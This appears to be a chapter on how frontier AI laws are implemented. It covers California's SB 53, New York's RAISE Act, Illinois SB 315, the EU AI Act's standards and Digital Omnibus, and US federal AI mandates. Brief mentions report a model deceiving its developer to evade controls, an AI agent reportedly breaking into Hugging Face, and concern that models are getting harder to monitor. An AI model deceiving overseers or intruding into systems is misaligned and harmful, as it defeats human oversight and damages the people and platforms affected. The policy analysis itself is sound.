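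Besides the deadlines, SB 53 also changed which incidents developers must report. SB 1047 would have required a developer to report the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, within 72 hours if the theft clearly increased the risk of a critical harm, even if no one had yet been injured. Under SB 53, a theft of weights counts as a reportable "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or bodily injury. A regulator would therefore hear about some thefts only when it was too late to prevent the harm. SB 53 does require a report when a model deceives its developer to evade controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

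The fines are harder to compare. For a model trained with $1 billion of computation, SB 1047 allowed a first fine of up to $100 million, but only if the violation had caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. SB 53 allows a fine for failing to publish a document, even if no one is hurt. Its maximum fine, $1 million, is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold, and less for any larger one. SB 53's fines apply only to large developers, so a smaller developer that failed to report an incident would break the law without facing them.

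### New York's second negotiation

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. That version, S. 6953-B, prohibited developers from deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Earlier drafts had also required independent audits and protected whistleblowers. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the final act omits both provisions.

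The largest changes came after the vote. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on condition that legislators would amend it, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Hochul objected that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The governor is therefore the documented source of the changes, whoever may have lobbied for them. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, replaced the entire original article with a text modelled on California's. It removed the ban on risky releases and cut the maximum fines by 90%. New York kept its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents but adopted California's narrower definition of an incident.

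Veto player theory helps explain why the two states got different results. California's legislature sent Newsom a finished bill, and he preferred having no law to signing it. In New York, Hochul could negotiate the text before signing, much like the governor who sets the terms in the dam example, and the state got a law close to what she wanted.

Moe's theory fits New York less well. We would expect an agency shaped by its opponents to be weak, but S. 8828 creates an office in the Department of Financial Services that can write binding rules and consider additional reporting requirements. Large developers must register with it and pay its costs. California's law has no comparable regulator. The state's Office of Emergency Services mainly receives and reviews reports, and another department can only recommend changes to the compute threshold. New York also requires developers to describe "in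 detail" how they "handle" each risk issue, while California requires them to describe how they "approach" it. How much these differences matter will depend on the rules the new office writes.

### Illinois brings back the audit

Illinois legislators started with the text the other two states share and added a yearly independent audit for large developers. The Illinois Senate passed SB 315 by 52 votes to 5 in May 2026 and the House by 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July.

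CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* reports that a coalition of AI startups called the bill's audit requirement expensive and complained that Illinois was departing from the standard shared by California and New York. The state Senate's Republican leader, John Curran, said that nothing in the bill would stop a next-door neighbour from acting as the auditor. OpenAI and Anthropic testified in support of the bill.

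Sponsors then amended the bill in response to requests from Senate Republicans, Anthropic, the state's emergency management agency and Secure AI, a non-profit that campaigns for AI regulation. The amendments delayed the effective deadline from 2027 to 2028 and made clear that the law creates no civil liability. But they also specified who may carry out an audit and what it must include. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes these rules. Auditors need demonstrated competence and experience of working with experts in frontier model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the findings. The auditor can see unredacted documents, and the developer must publish a summary and a redacted report. Curran's objection was a good one, and answering it made the audit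 stronger. The trade association TechNet still objected that auditors would have to make subjective judgements without established national standards.

Illinois restored the audit requirement from SB 1047, but its audit covers less. Under SB 1047, the auditor would have checked the developer's duties to take reasonable care, secure the model and maintain a shutdown capability, and a state agency would have issued regulations for auditors to follow. The Illinois auditor judges whether a developer has substantially complied with a law that contains none of those general duties. A developer could therefore pass by writing a modest framework and following it, though the audit would still make it harder to publish an ambitious framework and then ignore it.

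Illinois also protects employees who report dangers. New York has no such provision, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) points out.

### Were the laws hollowed out?

It is easy to argue from the texts that the bills were weakened. SB 1047 would have barred developers from releasing a dangerous model and required them to be able to switch it off. None of the three final state laws does either. They mostly require developers to document what they do, so companies that would have had to change their products under SB 1047 now mainly have to change their paperwork. The legislatures acknowledge that little of what the laws require was new. SB 53, for example, includes a finding that the major developers had already made published safety frameworks an industry best practice.

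The other reading is that a narrower law may do more than a strict one that a governor vetoes, since SB 1047 never became law and so could not have prevented any harm. The three laws turn a voluntary promise into one that an attorney general can enforce, and they give governments reports that they had no right to before. Newsom presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, and New York and Illinois copied most of it. Leicht argued in 2024 that early attempts at binding regulation aroused lasting opposition for little gain, and that advocates should have concentrated on building expert public institutions first.

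People disagree partly because they compare the laws with different things. All three laws are much weaker than what Wiener first proposed, but they are an advance on having no law, though perhaps a small one. Neither comparison establishes regulatory capture in the narrow sense. Anthropic had a part in amending SB 1047, but it also supported the Illinois audit, and some of the changes that companies requested made the rules clearer. Showing capture would also require evidence that the public would have been better off with the duties that legislators removed. That is plausible for the reporting of stolen weights, because the narrower definition deprives the state of an early warning. It is less certain for a general duty of reasonable care, because AI has few settled safety standards, and developers and courts would have had to work out what the duty required.

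Easy passage is no evidence that a law works. A unanimous vote in the Illinois House may mean that the drafters found a sensible compromise, or that the bill required little that anyone objected to. New York's law and the first Illinois duties take effect only in January 2027, and California's first yearly summary of incident reports is not due before then.

Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton Accountable AI Lab, told reporters that SB 315 built on what lawmakers thought was politically achievable. In CNHI's report, he asks whether such laws will lead to stronger ones or make modest standards the long-term norm. The audit requirement is one piece of evidence that they will lead to stronger ones, since another state enacted it less than two years after Newsom's veto. No state has yet enacted the release ban or the shutdown requirement.

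## What changes between a law and its detailed rules?

New York's legislators gave a new office the power to write binding rules for frontier developers, leaving it to fill in part of their law. Most regulatory laws delegate details in this way, and the people who write the delegated rules can strengthen, weaken or delay what the legislature voted for.

### Why legislators choose vague words

Suppose the dam bill needs 51 votes in a chamber of 100. Forty members think an engineer is "independent" only if her firm earns nothing else from the dam's owner. Another 35 would accept any engineer the owner does not employ directly. The other 25 oppose inspections altogether. If each of the first two groups would vote against the other's definition, neither definition can pass. A bill that requires an "independent" engineer without defining the word gets 75 votes.

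The vague word leaves the dam safety agency to settle their disagreement. Political scientist Richard Matland wrote in *Synthesizing the Implementation Literature* (1995) that many legislative compromises depend on language vague enough for different people to interpret the same act differently.

Legislators may also choose vague wording in good faith, because they don't know how to measure what they want or because they expect the technology to change. An agency can usually correct a definition faster than a legislature can. But opponents of a policy can use a vague phrase to resist it, whatever the reason for the wording. In 1955 the US Supreme Court ordered the desegregation of public schools "with all deliberate speed". Southern states used the phrase to justify their resistance, and many had no substantial integration until the late 1960s, after further court rulings.

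### Matland's model of ambiguity and conflict

Matland wanted to settle a dispute between two schools of research. Top-down scholars started from the law and asked whether officials had carried it out, while bottom-up scholars started from local officials and asked what they did. He argued that each school was right about some policies, depending on how ambiguous a policy's goals and methods were and how much the people with a stake in it disagreed. Combining these two factors gives four types of implementation.

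| Type | Ambiguity | Conflict | What decides the result | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Administrative | Low | Low | Resources | Smallpox eradication |
| Political | Low | High | Power | Busing pupils to desegregate schools |
| Experimental | High | Low | Local conditions, including who takes part | Head Start, an American preschool programme |
| Symbolic | High | High | The strength of local coalitions | Community action agencies in the War on Poverty |

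In administrative implementation, the people carrying out a programme know what to do and have few objections, so it works if it has enough money and staff. In political implementation, the instructions are just as clear, but some of the people who must follow them object, so someone has to force them to comply or offer them something in return.

Experimental implementation has broad support but no agreed method. Each place tries something different, and the results vary with the people and resources available. Matland thought such programmes could be valuable if somebody studied the variation and learned from it. Symbolic implementation also varies, because different groups win in different places. The name is slightly misleading, since a strong local coalition can achieve a great deal under a symbolic policy.

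The model suggests that following the advice to "write clearer laws" has a drawback. A clear definition of "independent" would have helped the dam agency, but it would also have shown 35 or 40 legislators that they had lost. The model is less useful for prediction because it has no scale for measuring ambiguity or conflict, so two observers can put the same law in different cells.

### Who influences the detailed rules?

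American federal agencies usually publish a proposed rule, invite comments from anyone, and then publish a final rule. In *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee tested whether companies benefit more than others from this procedure. They analysed more than 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001 to see whether final rules moved in the direction commenters had asked for.

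Only business commenters had an important influence on the final rules, and their influence grew as their share of the comments rose. These results contradicted earlier studies and cast doubt on the hope that open consultation would make rulemaking more democratic.

The sample averages roughly fifty comments per rule, so it consists mostly of routine rules and may not generalize to famous controversies. A correlation between comments and changes also cannot show why an agency agreed; companies may have sent better evidence about what a rule would cost or whether it would work. But comparing proposed and final rules misses any influence companies had on the proposal itself, so the study may understate their advantage.

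Other research qualifies this finding. In *Assessing Inter-Institutional Attention to and Influence on Government Regulations* (2006), Susan Webb Yackee studied 40 rules and 1,444 comments from interest groups, and found that the groups had less influence when Congress was paying attention. Maraam Dwidar, interviewed by the Niskanen Center about her research, found that agencies respond especially to coalitions of different kinds of organisation. Groups outside business may therefore have more influence if they work with organisations unlike themselves.

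A draft rule can change again when the White House's Office of Management and Budget reviews it. Haeder and Yackee (2015), in *Influence and the Administrative Process*, examined more than 1,500 such reviewed rules. Rules were more likely to change when groups lobbied the office, including when only business groups did, but not when only public interest groups did.

These studies cover the United States, where public officials write the rules and the drafts are easy to compare. The European Union's AI Act leaves much of the detail to private standards bodies, whose drafts are harder to obtain.

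### The AI Act's missing standards

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. It bans a few uses of AI and imposes separate duties on providers of general-purpose models. Its longest list of requirements is for "high-risk" systems. Some systems are high-risk because of how people use them, for example in education, employment or law enforcement, and others because they are safety components of regulated products such as medical devices.

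The Act requires providers of high-risk systems to reduce the remaining risks until they are "acceptable" and to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, but it does not give numbers for either. An engineer could not tell from the law whether a recruitment tool that wrongly rejects one good candidate in fifty has an appropriate level of accuracy.

Harmonised standards are supposed to supply the answer. The European Commission asks two private organisations, the European Committee for Standardization (CEN) and its electrotechnical counterpart (CENELEC), to write them. Experts sent by national standards bodies draft the text in a joint committee, JTC 21. The Commission then checks each standard against the Act and, if satisfied, lists it in the EU's Official Journal, according to its *General FAQ*. From then on, authorities presume that a provider who follows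 the standard meets the legal requirements it covers. Providers can prove compliance in other ways, but most will probably prefer the standard because it is safer.

A technical committee therefore has to decide questions that are partly political, such as how much risk to people's rights is acceptable. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, received one about this arrangement from someone who had pressed the Commission on the transparency rules for CEN and CENELEC and on the mix of experts in JTC 21. In November 2026 the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more openness, according to her office's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

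The standards were also late. IAPP's *European Commission misses deadline for AI Act guidance on high-risk systems* reports that CEN and CENELEC missed a deadline in autumn 2025 and began aiming for the end of 2026. That was months after the high-risk duties were due to start, on 2 August 2026. The Commission was also late with its guidance on which systems count as high-risk.

Adam Leon Smith, a specialist in AI standards, gives several reasons for the delay. The subject was complex, the standards bodies had few resources, and the timetable was tight from the start. Existing international standards did not cover everything in the Act. JTC 21, one of the largest and most diverse European standards committees in memory, also had to reach consensus. Its diversity made it harder to work quickly, yet the complaint to the Ombudsman suggests that some people thought it was not diverse enough.

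In October 2025 the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC tried to catch up by removing an approval step. A draft normally goes through a public enquiry and then a formal vote by the national members. Under the change, a draft with a positive result at the enquiry could skip the vote, and the committee would deal with any comments in the next version of the standard (CEN and CENELEC, 2025). The law firm CMS reports that a smaller group would also finish the most delayed drafts, and that several committee members warned of damage to consensus and serious unintended consequences. The shortcut saves time, but a valid objection at the enquiry may not affect the version that companies first use.

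The first harmonised standard took effect on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. That was more than two years after the Act entered into force and ten weeks after the original start date for high-risk duties. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) notes that companies that follow the standard are presumed to comply with Article 17, which requires a quality management system, meaning procedures for designing, testing and checking products. The standard is useful, but it does not specify how accurate the recruitment tool has to be.

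### The code of practice for general-purpose models

The EU used a code of practice for general-purpose models as a stopgap until standards exist. Independent experts chaired the drafting, and nearly a thousand people and organisations took part. Model providers also had separate workshops with the chairs. Three drafts appeared between November 2024 and March 2025, and the final version followed in July 2025.

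The clearest change was to the list of systemic risks that providers of the most powerful models must always assess. The first draft listed six: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; automated AI research; manipulation; and large-scale discrimination. The third draft and the final code omit automated AI research and large-scale discrimination from the compulsory list, leaving four.

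Neither subject disappeared completely. The final code treats the ability to automate AI research as a possible source of other risks, and has providers consider threats to fundamental rights when they look for further systemic risks. But a provider now has more freedom to conclude that discrimination by its model is not a systemic risk. Civil society groups objected to this in the third draft. A defender of the change could answer that other parts of the Act deal with discrimination in hiring or policing, where it happens.

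The number of safety commitments also fell, from sixteen in the third draft to ten in the final code. This is weaker evidence of dilution, because the drafters merged some commitments and a long list can be repetitive.

Signing the code is voluntary. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed all of it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act and show another way of doing so.

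### What the Digital Omnibus changed

In November 2025, before most of the high-risk duties had started, the Commission proposed amending the Act. The resulting Digital Omnibus on AI, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline.

| Subject | Before the Omnibus | After it |
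|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as recruitment | Duties start on 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | Duties start on 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Staff knowledge of AI | Companies must ensure a sufficient level | Companies must take measures to support it |
| Simplified quality management | Microenterprises only | All small and medium-sized enterprises without partner or linked companies |
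| Lower cap on fines | Small and medium-sized enterprises | Also "small mid-caps", which have outgrown that category |
| National test environments for new AI systems | Ready by August 2026 | Ready by August 2027 |

The Commission had proposed that the high-risk duties start once standards and other support were available, and by the new dates at the latest. The adopted text sets fixed dates instead. This gives companies more certainty, and slow work on standards can no longer postpone the duties unless legislators change the law again.

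Most of the AI Act will no longer apply directly to industrial machinery, which has its own EU safety law. Manufacturers had complained of having to satisfy two sets of rules. The Commission must instead write equivalent AI requirements into the machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. Workers should end up with the same protection, but that depends on another set of delegated rules that the Commission has yet to finish. For other products, the Omnibus narrows the definition of a safety component to exclude features that only improve convenience or efficiency, unless their failure would endanger health or safety.

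Smaller companies can also use a simplified form for their technical documentation, and assessors must accept it. Small mid-caps get this concession too.

Other changes make the law stricter. Since 2 December 2026 the Act has banned AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. A provider breaks the ban if its system is meant to produce such material, or if such material is a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider has not taken "reasonable and adequate" precautions. A user breaks the ban only by trying to make such material. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of turnover, according to the guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

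The Omnibus also strengthens the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. With some exceptions, the office alone now supervises AI systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also developed the underlying model. It alone also supervises AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. It can enter business premises, demand access to a system and make a company's promises binding. If a company refuses to cooperate, the office can impose a daily penalty of up to 5% of average daily turnover. For a company with €36.5 billion in yearly turnover, that is up to €5 million a day.

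These powers require staff who understand the systems they inspect. The Omnibus requires "adequate resources" for the office but leaves the amount to the normal budget procedure. Legislators have again used a vague word, and those who write the EU's budget will decide what "adequate" means.

### Enforcement in late 2026

The Omnibus did not delay the duties on general-purpose models. They began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. A few days earlier, news emerged that an AI agent running on two OpenAI models had broken into Hugging Face, an American platform for AI developers. In *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, Soares (2026) reports that researchers and campaigners urged the Commission to use its powers early. Chloé Touzet of the non-profit SaferAI expected the first three to six months to set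 the tone for years.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August and describes two sets of questions. One went to developers of some of the most advanced models and covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks with the office.

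*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents: how many there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed as a result. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. The newsletter describes an open letter from three organisations, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers. The signatories want the Commission to follow its questions with evaluations and, where necessary, fines or removal from the market. They point out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and want the EU to be able to check those declarations.

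Four months is too short to judge enforcement by its fines. Asking questions is a normal first step, and the Commission can evaluate a model itself if the answers are inadequate. The requests show that the AI Office is active, but not yet that any company has made its models safer because of them.

### Was the delay only a matter of timing?

The legislators who adopted the Omnibus justify the delay on practical grounds. According to the preamble, standards, guidance and the creation of national authorities were all late, which would have made compliance more expensive than expected. The preamble also states that the changes will not reduce the level of protection. The timing of the first standard supports part of this account, because in August 2026 providers would have had to meet the high-risk requirements without any harmonised standard.

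Laura Caroli, who worked on the original negotiations in the European Parliament, argues in *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus* that the debate puts too much blame on the standards. The standards make the Act easier to apply but are not legally necessary, because companies can show compliance in other ways. Many member states had also not fully set up their national enforcement authorities, which are legally necessary. On her account, governments were postponing the law partly because they had not finished this work themselves.

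Critics see the delay as a concession to industry. Companies on both sides of the Atlantic had lobbied for it, and the trade group Chamber of Progress argued that they deserved the same extra time that policymakers had given themselves. That is a fair argument about deadlines, but a later start also has lasting effects, because the high-risk duties generally do not cover a system already on the market when they begin, unless its design later changes significantly. *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026) reports the fear that some sensitive systems could escape the rules permanently.

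A recruitment tool launched in November 2026 would have had to meet the high-risk duties from the first day under the old date. Under the new date, it can stay on sale indefinitely without meeting them, as long as its design does not change much. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case, and software companies often redesign their products. Few systems may therefore stay exempt permanently, but for any that do, the Omnibus has removed the protection the duties would have provided.

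Missing standards also cannot explain every amendment. They are a reason to postpone duties, but not to narrow the definition of a safety component or soften the duty on staff knowledge. Those changes reduced what the law requires, and their supporters have to defend them as improvements. But the Omnibus benefited European manufacturers and smaller companies more obviously than the largest AI developers. It left the largest developers' duties for general-purpose models on schedule and gave the AI Office more power over their products. The record shows that businesses lobbied for relief and received some, which falls short of regulatory capture in the narrow sense.

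Vera Lúcia Raposo, in Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the Omnibus gave companies more time without repairing the Act's design. One standard is supposed to work for healthcare, policing and education, but a version that suits one of them may be nearly meaningless for another. Few organisations are qualified to assess AI products under several laws at once. A company that didn't know in 2026 which assessments it needed may still not know in 2027. She does praise the ban on sexual deepfakes for identifying and closing a specific gap.

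A commentary on Jean-Monnet-Saar, a European law site, similarly criticises the original proposal as piecemeal, because it makes very technical changes to a law not yet fully in operation. Raposo's argument is persuasive on the standards, because an extra sixteen months will not make hospitals and police forces more alike. But it is too pessimistic if the main obstacle was unfinished work, as Smith's explanation partly suggests. The remaining standards will show which of them is more nearly right, especially if they specify for providers what accuracy is "appropriate" in a particular use.

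### Where does the Act fit in Matland's model?

The high-risk duties fit best in the symbolic cell of Matland's model, because their central terms are ambiguous and companies, governments and campaigners disagree about how strict the duties should be. For such cases, the model predicts that the outcome will depend on which coalition is strongest where the detailed decisions are made. This helps explain the argument over who sits on JTC 21, since the committee's members help decide what the law requires.

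Matland's account also fits poorly because its coalitions are local and he expected results to differ from place to place. A harmonised standard applies across the whole EU, so a group that gets its way in JTC 21 does so for all 27 countries. Local differences should appear later, when national authorities start to enforce the duties with different budgets and levels of enthusiasm.

Some of the ambiguity also comes from ignorance, because engineers do not yet have agreed ways to measure the robustness of many AI systems. This would be true even if everyone wanted the same law. It is typical of experimental implementation, where it makes sense to try several methods and compare the results. A harmonised standard instead encourages companies to adopt one method early.

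Different parts of the Act also belong in different cells. The ban on sexual deepfakes has a fairly clear aim and wide support, so its success should depend mainly on whether authorities have the means to find offenders. Enforcement against OpenAI or Meta looks more like political implementation. The Commission has to use its power against companies that are also powerful, while under pressure from an American government that objects to European fines on its technology companies.

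The model also treats the law as fixed and describes what happens after it passes. In this case, the detailed rules were so hard to write that legislators changed the law itself before most of the high-risk duties applied to anyone.

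## What do officials do with the policies they are given?

Once a law's rules are finished, officials still have to apply them, as the two overworked engineers in the dam example did when they kept granting extensions. In *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), the political scientist Michael Lipsky developed a theory about such officials, whom he called street-level bureaucrats. They include teachers, police officers and social workers, and they have real discretion in how they apply a policy to individual cases.

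### More work than time

Lipsky argues that street-level bureaucrats nearly always face more demand than they can meet. Hiring more of them helps less than expected, because a better service attracts people who had stopped asking for it. The bureaucrats' goals are often vague or in conflict, and supervisors see few of their decisions, such as whether a police officer arrests somebody on the street or which pupil a teacher helps during a lesson.

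Officials cope by rationing, simplifying and sorting. They ration a service when they let queues grow or avoid advertising it to people entitled to it. They simplify when they use a rule of thumb instead of a full assessment. They also sort cases by how much effort each deserves, and are tempted to favour those most likely to end well. Over time these habits become the office's routine, and new colleagues learn them along with the rules. Lipsky concluded that such routines effectively become the policy, because they are what the public experiences.

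Suppose the two dam engineers have 1,600 hours a year between them for dams. Reading a report properly takes eight hours, so 120 reports take 960. Forty of the reports describe a serious defect, and making an owner repair one takes 40 hours of visits, letters and legal work. Pursuing all 40 owners would take 1,600 hours, but the engineers have only 640 left, enough for 16. No legislator decided which 16, so the engineers choose. They might pick the dams above the largest towns, or the owners who will pay quickly and make the year's figures look good. They could also skim the reports, which would save time but mean finding fewer defects. A third engineer working only on dams would close the gap, at least until people downstream noticed that complaints were being answered and sent in more.

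In 1977, Richard Weatherley and Lipsky described how schools responded to a Massachusetts law that required them to assess children with special needs individually. The schools limited the number of assessments and favoured certain children, such as those who disrupted lessons.

A recent British example comes from services for similar children. Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues (2026), in *Fault Lines*, interviewed 17 policymakers, practitioners and people from charities and similar organisations about AI in local government. Under national guidance in 2024, civil servants were never to put sensitive or personal data into public AI tools. Several participants said council staff were secretly using ChatGPT anyway and pasting internal case notes into it. Participants also complained that staff lacked training and that national policy gave councils too little concrete guidance. This looks like simplification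 under pressure, although 17 interviews, some arranged through the researchers' own contacts, cannot show how common it is.

The officials Lipsky describes mostly deal with people who have little power over them. A pupil or a benefit claimant usually can't go elsewhere or hire a lawyer. But a large company may know more than the official who regulates it, and can take her to court. A shortage of time should push her towards routines too, but those routines may suit the company.

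### Top-down and bottom-up research

Lipsky's work contributed to the dispute between top-down and bottom-up researchers that Matland later tried to settle. Sabatier (1986) reviewed both sides in *Top-Down and Bottom-Up Approaches to Implementation Research*, though he was not neutral, since he and Daniel Mazmanian had developed one of the leading top-down models.

Like other top-down researchers, Sabatier and Mazmanian measured how far results departed from the law, but they accepted that nobody can control street-level bureaucrats tightly. They thought legislators could keep these officials within acceptable bounds if six conditions held: clear objectives, a sound theory of what causes the problem, a legal structure that encourages compliance, committed and skilful officials, lasting political support, and no economic or social upheaval that undermines the programme. Researchers applied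 these conditions to more than twenty cases. Sabatier later dropped clear objectives from the list, but found that each of the other conditions mattered in many cases.

California's coastal commissions illustrate the legal condition. They had all the authority they needed to protect scenic views, and they did it well. They were worse at opening beaches to the public, which required the cooperation of at least half a dozen other agencies.

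Benny Hjern and his colleagues studied implementation from the bottom up. In one study they took a random sample of small firms in an area and asked what problems they had, what they did about them and whom they contacted. They then followed those contacts to banks, local officials and national agencies. In a study of job training in Sweden, they concluded that success depended far more on the skills of particular local people than on central government. Richard Elmore, who proposed designing policies backwards from the point of delivery, also took a bottom-up approach.

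The most damaging objection to the top-down approach is that it can exaggerate the importance of the law it starts from. When Kenneth Hanf studied pollution control in the Netherlands from the bottom up, he found that energy policy and fuel prices affected what firms did about pollution more than the government's pollution programmes did. Sabatier conceded that a top-down researcher would have struggled to reach that conclusion.

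The bottom-up approach has a different weakness. It takes officials' attitudes and powers as given. Interviews with California's coastal officials would have shown that most of them cared about the environment, but not that the law's framers had made sympathetic officials more likely by dividing appointments between state and local governments. Similarly, a bottom-up researcher would have noticed that environmental groups often went to court over air pollution, but could have missed that the drafters of the 1970 Clean Air Act had worked to give them the right to sue.

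Another objection, on democratic grounds, is that researchers who stop distinguishing between making a policy and carrying it out can no longer tell whether elected politicians or civil servants made the important choices. Sabatier recommended the top-down approach where one programme dominates, and the bottom-up approach where many organisations share the work or where local differences are the main interest. The coastal commissions are an encouraging case for policy designers because their founders influenced who would hold discretion, even though they could not remove it.

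### Unwilling or unable?

An official may fail to carry out a policy because she doesn't want to or because she can't. More money will not help much if an agency's officials dislike the law, and an agency with no engineers can't carry it out even under threat.

Sabatier found that support from the implementing agency was probably the most consistently important of his conditions. In six of the cases, legislators secured it by creating a new organisation. Programmes suffered where legislators could not choose a sympathetic agency, as with American programmes for disadvantaged schoolchildren.

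Other evidence suggests that officials are unable to carry out policies. *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance* (Lawrence, Cui and Ho, 2023) cites a study of 22,000 regulations reviewed by a White House office, which found that vacant leadership posts, too few staff and heavy workloads delayed even the president's own priorities. The president presumably wanted those rules, so unwillingness at the top is a poor explanation for the delay.

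The shortage may be getting worse. In *Bureaucratic Quality and the Gap between Implementation Burden and Administrative Capacities*, Xavier Fernández-i-Marín, Christoph Knill, Christina Steinbacher and Yves Steinebach (2023) compared the social and environmental policies that administrations in 21 OECD countries had to implement with their capacity to do so, over more than forty years. They found that democratic governments produce more policies than they can implement effectively. The gap varied by country and sector, and was smaller where the people who write policies also help carry them out, and where those who carry them out can easily make their concerns heard during drafting.

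That result fits Lipsky's account, since officials who receive new rules faster than new colleagues have to ration something. But it is a finding about averages, so it cannot show that officials neglected a particular rule because they lacked staff. A count of policies is also a poor measure of how much work each one takes.

In practice the two causes are hard to separate. An official who says she has no time for a task has also decided that other tasks matter more. Comparing similar agencies given the same instruction helps, because if one does the work thoroughly and another leaves it undone, the instruction was at least possible to follow.

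### Forty-five requirements for federal AI

Lawrence and colleagues made such a comparison for AI policy. They examined two executive orders and one act of Congress that together directed American federal agencies to promote AI, use it responsibly and be open about it. They listed every action the texts required of an agency, such as a report it "shall publish", and found 45. They then searched public records in October and November 2022 for evidence that agencies had carried out each one, giving agencies the benefit of the doubt where a requirement was ambiguous.

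| Law | Requirements | Confirmed as done | Could not be confirmed | Not done by the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Leadership Order (2019) | 23 | 9 | 13 | 1 |
| Trustworthy AI Order (2020) | 16 | 2 | 12 | 2 |
| AI in Government Act (2020) | 6 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Total | 45 | 12 | 26 | 7 |

The counts are based on the percentages that Lawrence and colleagues published. Their text gives the first total as 11, which does not match the 27% beside it, and their summary table has two column headings swapped. Neither error changes their main finding, that they could verify fewer than 40% of the requirements.

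Some of the failures were omissions. The government's personnel office had not created a job category for AI specialists or estimated how many each agency needed, and the White House budget office had not issued guidance on buying AI. Other documents were late, including the budget office's memorandum on how agencies should regulate AI, which came out about 16 months after its deadline.

That memorandum told agencies with regulatory powers to publish plans for AI by May 2021. Of the 41 agencies that probably had to, five had done so by November 2022. The Department of Energy wrote "None" in every section of its plan. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) identified 11 laws that let it regulate AI, more than 32 sets of AI-related information it was already collecting, and four planned regulatory actions. The difference suggests that agencies varied in how seriously they took the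 requirement, though Energy may have had less to report.

Agencies also had to publish a list of their uses of AI. Lawrence and colleagues found no list for 168 of the 220 agencies the order might have applied to. This figure overstates the failure, because the order did not make clear whether an agency that used no AI had to publish anything. But nearly half of the agencies that demonstrably used machine learning had published no list.

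Agencies may have met some of the 26 unconfirmed requirements. An agency can attend meetings, consider AI when it sets its research budget or share data with another department without leaving a public trace, and many of the requirements set no deadline and asked for no document. The lists and plans are different because they were meant to inform the public, so a plan that nobody outside the agency can find has failed even if it exists.

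Later evidence shows how much difference attention from the top can make. *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* (Wang, Suzgun and colleagues, 2025) found that, after a new executive order in 2023, 30 of the 35 largest agencies had published a compliance plan or a statement that they used no AI. The comparable rate for the earlier plans was 12%, although that covered a different set of agencies. GAO checked 13 of the order's requirements on AI management and talent and found that agencies had fully implemented all of them. Outside researchers had more trouble verifying progress, which is another reason to be careful with the 26.

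Of the chief AI officers whom agencies had named publicly, 89% also held another senior post, such as chief information officer. In their budget requests for 2025, 65% of agencies asked for no money specifically for AI. Apart from the Defense Department, which asked for $435 million, those that did ask wanted an average of $270,000 for the officer's work. Of the 42 agencies that filed full plans, 28 reported obstacles to using AI responsibly, most commonly a lack of resources, skilled staff and technical infrastructure. Only nine explained in detail how they were implementing safeguards on generative AI. Wang and colleagues found that agencies had clearly improved at producing documents, but there is much weaker evidence that they could do the work those documents describe.

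Training also has gaps. The AI Training Act of 2022 does not explicitly cover the specialists who award federal grants, according to *One Bad NOFO?* (2025), a study of AI in grantmaking. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) cites a count that found explicit AI safeguards in only nine of 407 AI-related funding notices.

Agencies had little time to do better. The 2023 order contained more than 100 requirements, according to GAO, and President Trump rescinded it in January 2025. According to Gaikwad and colleagues, the replacement rules issued that April still required lists of AI uses, human oversight and a right of appeal, but no longer required agencies to tell people about AI use or let them opt out.

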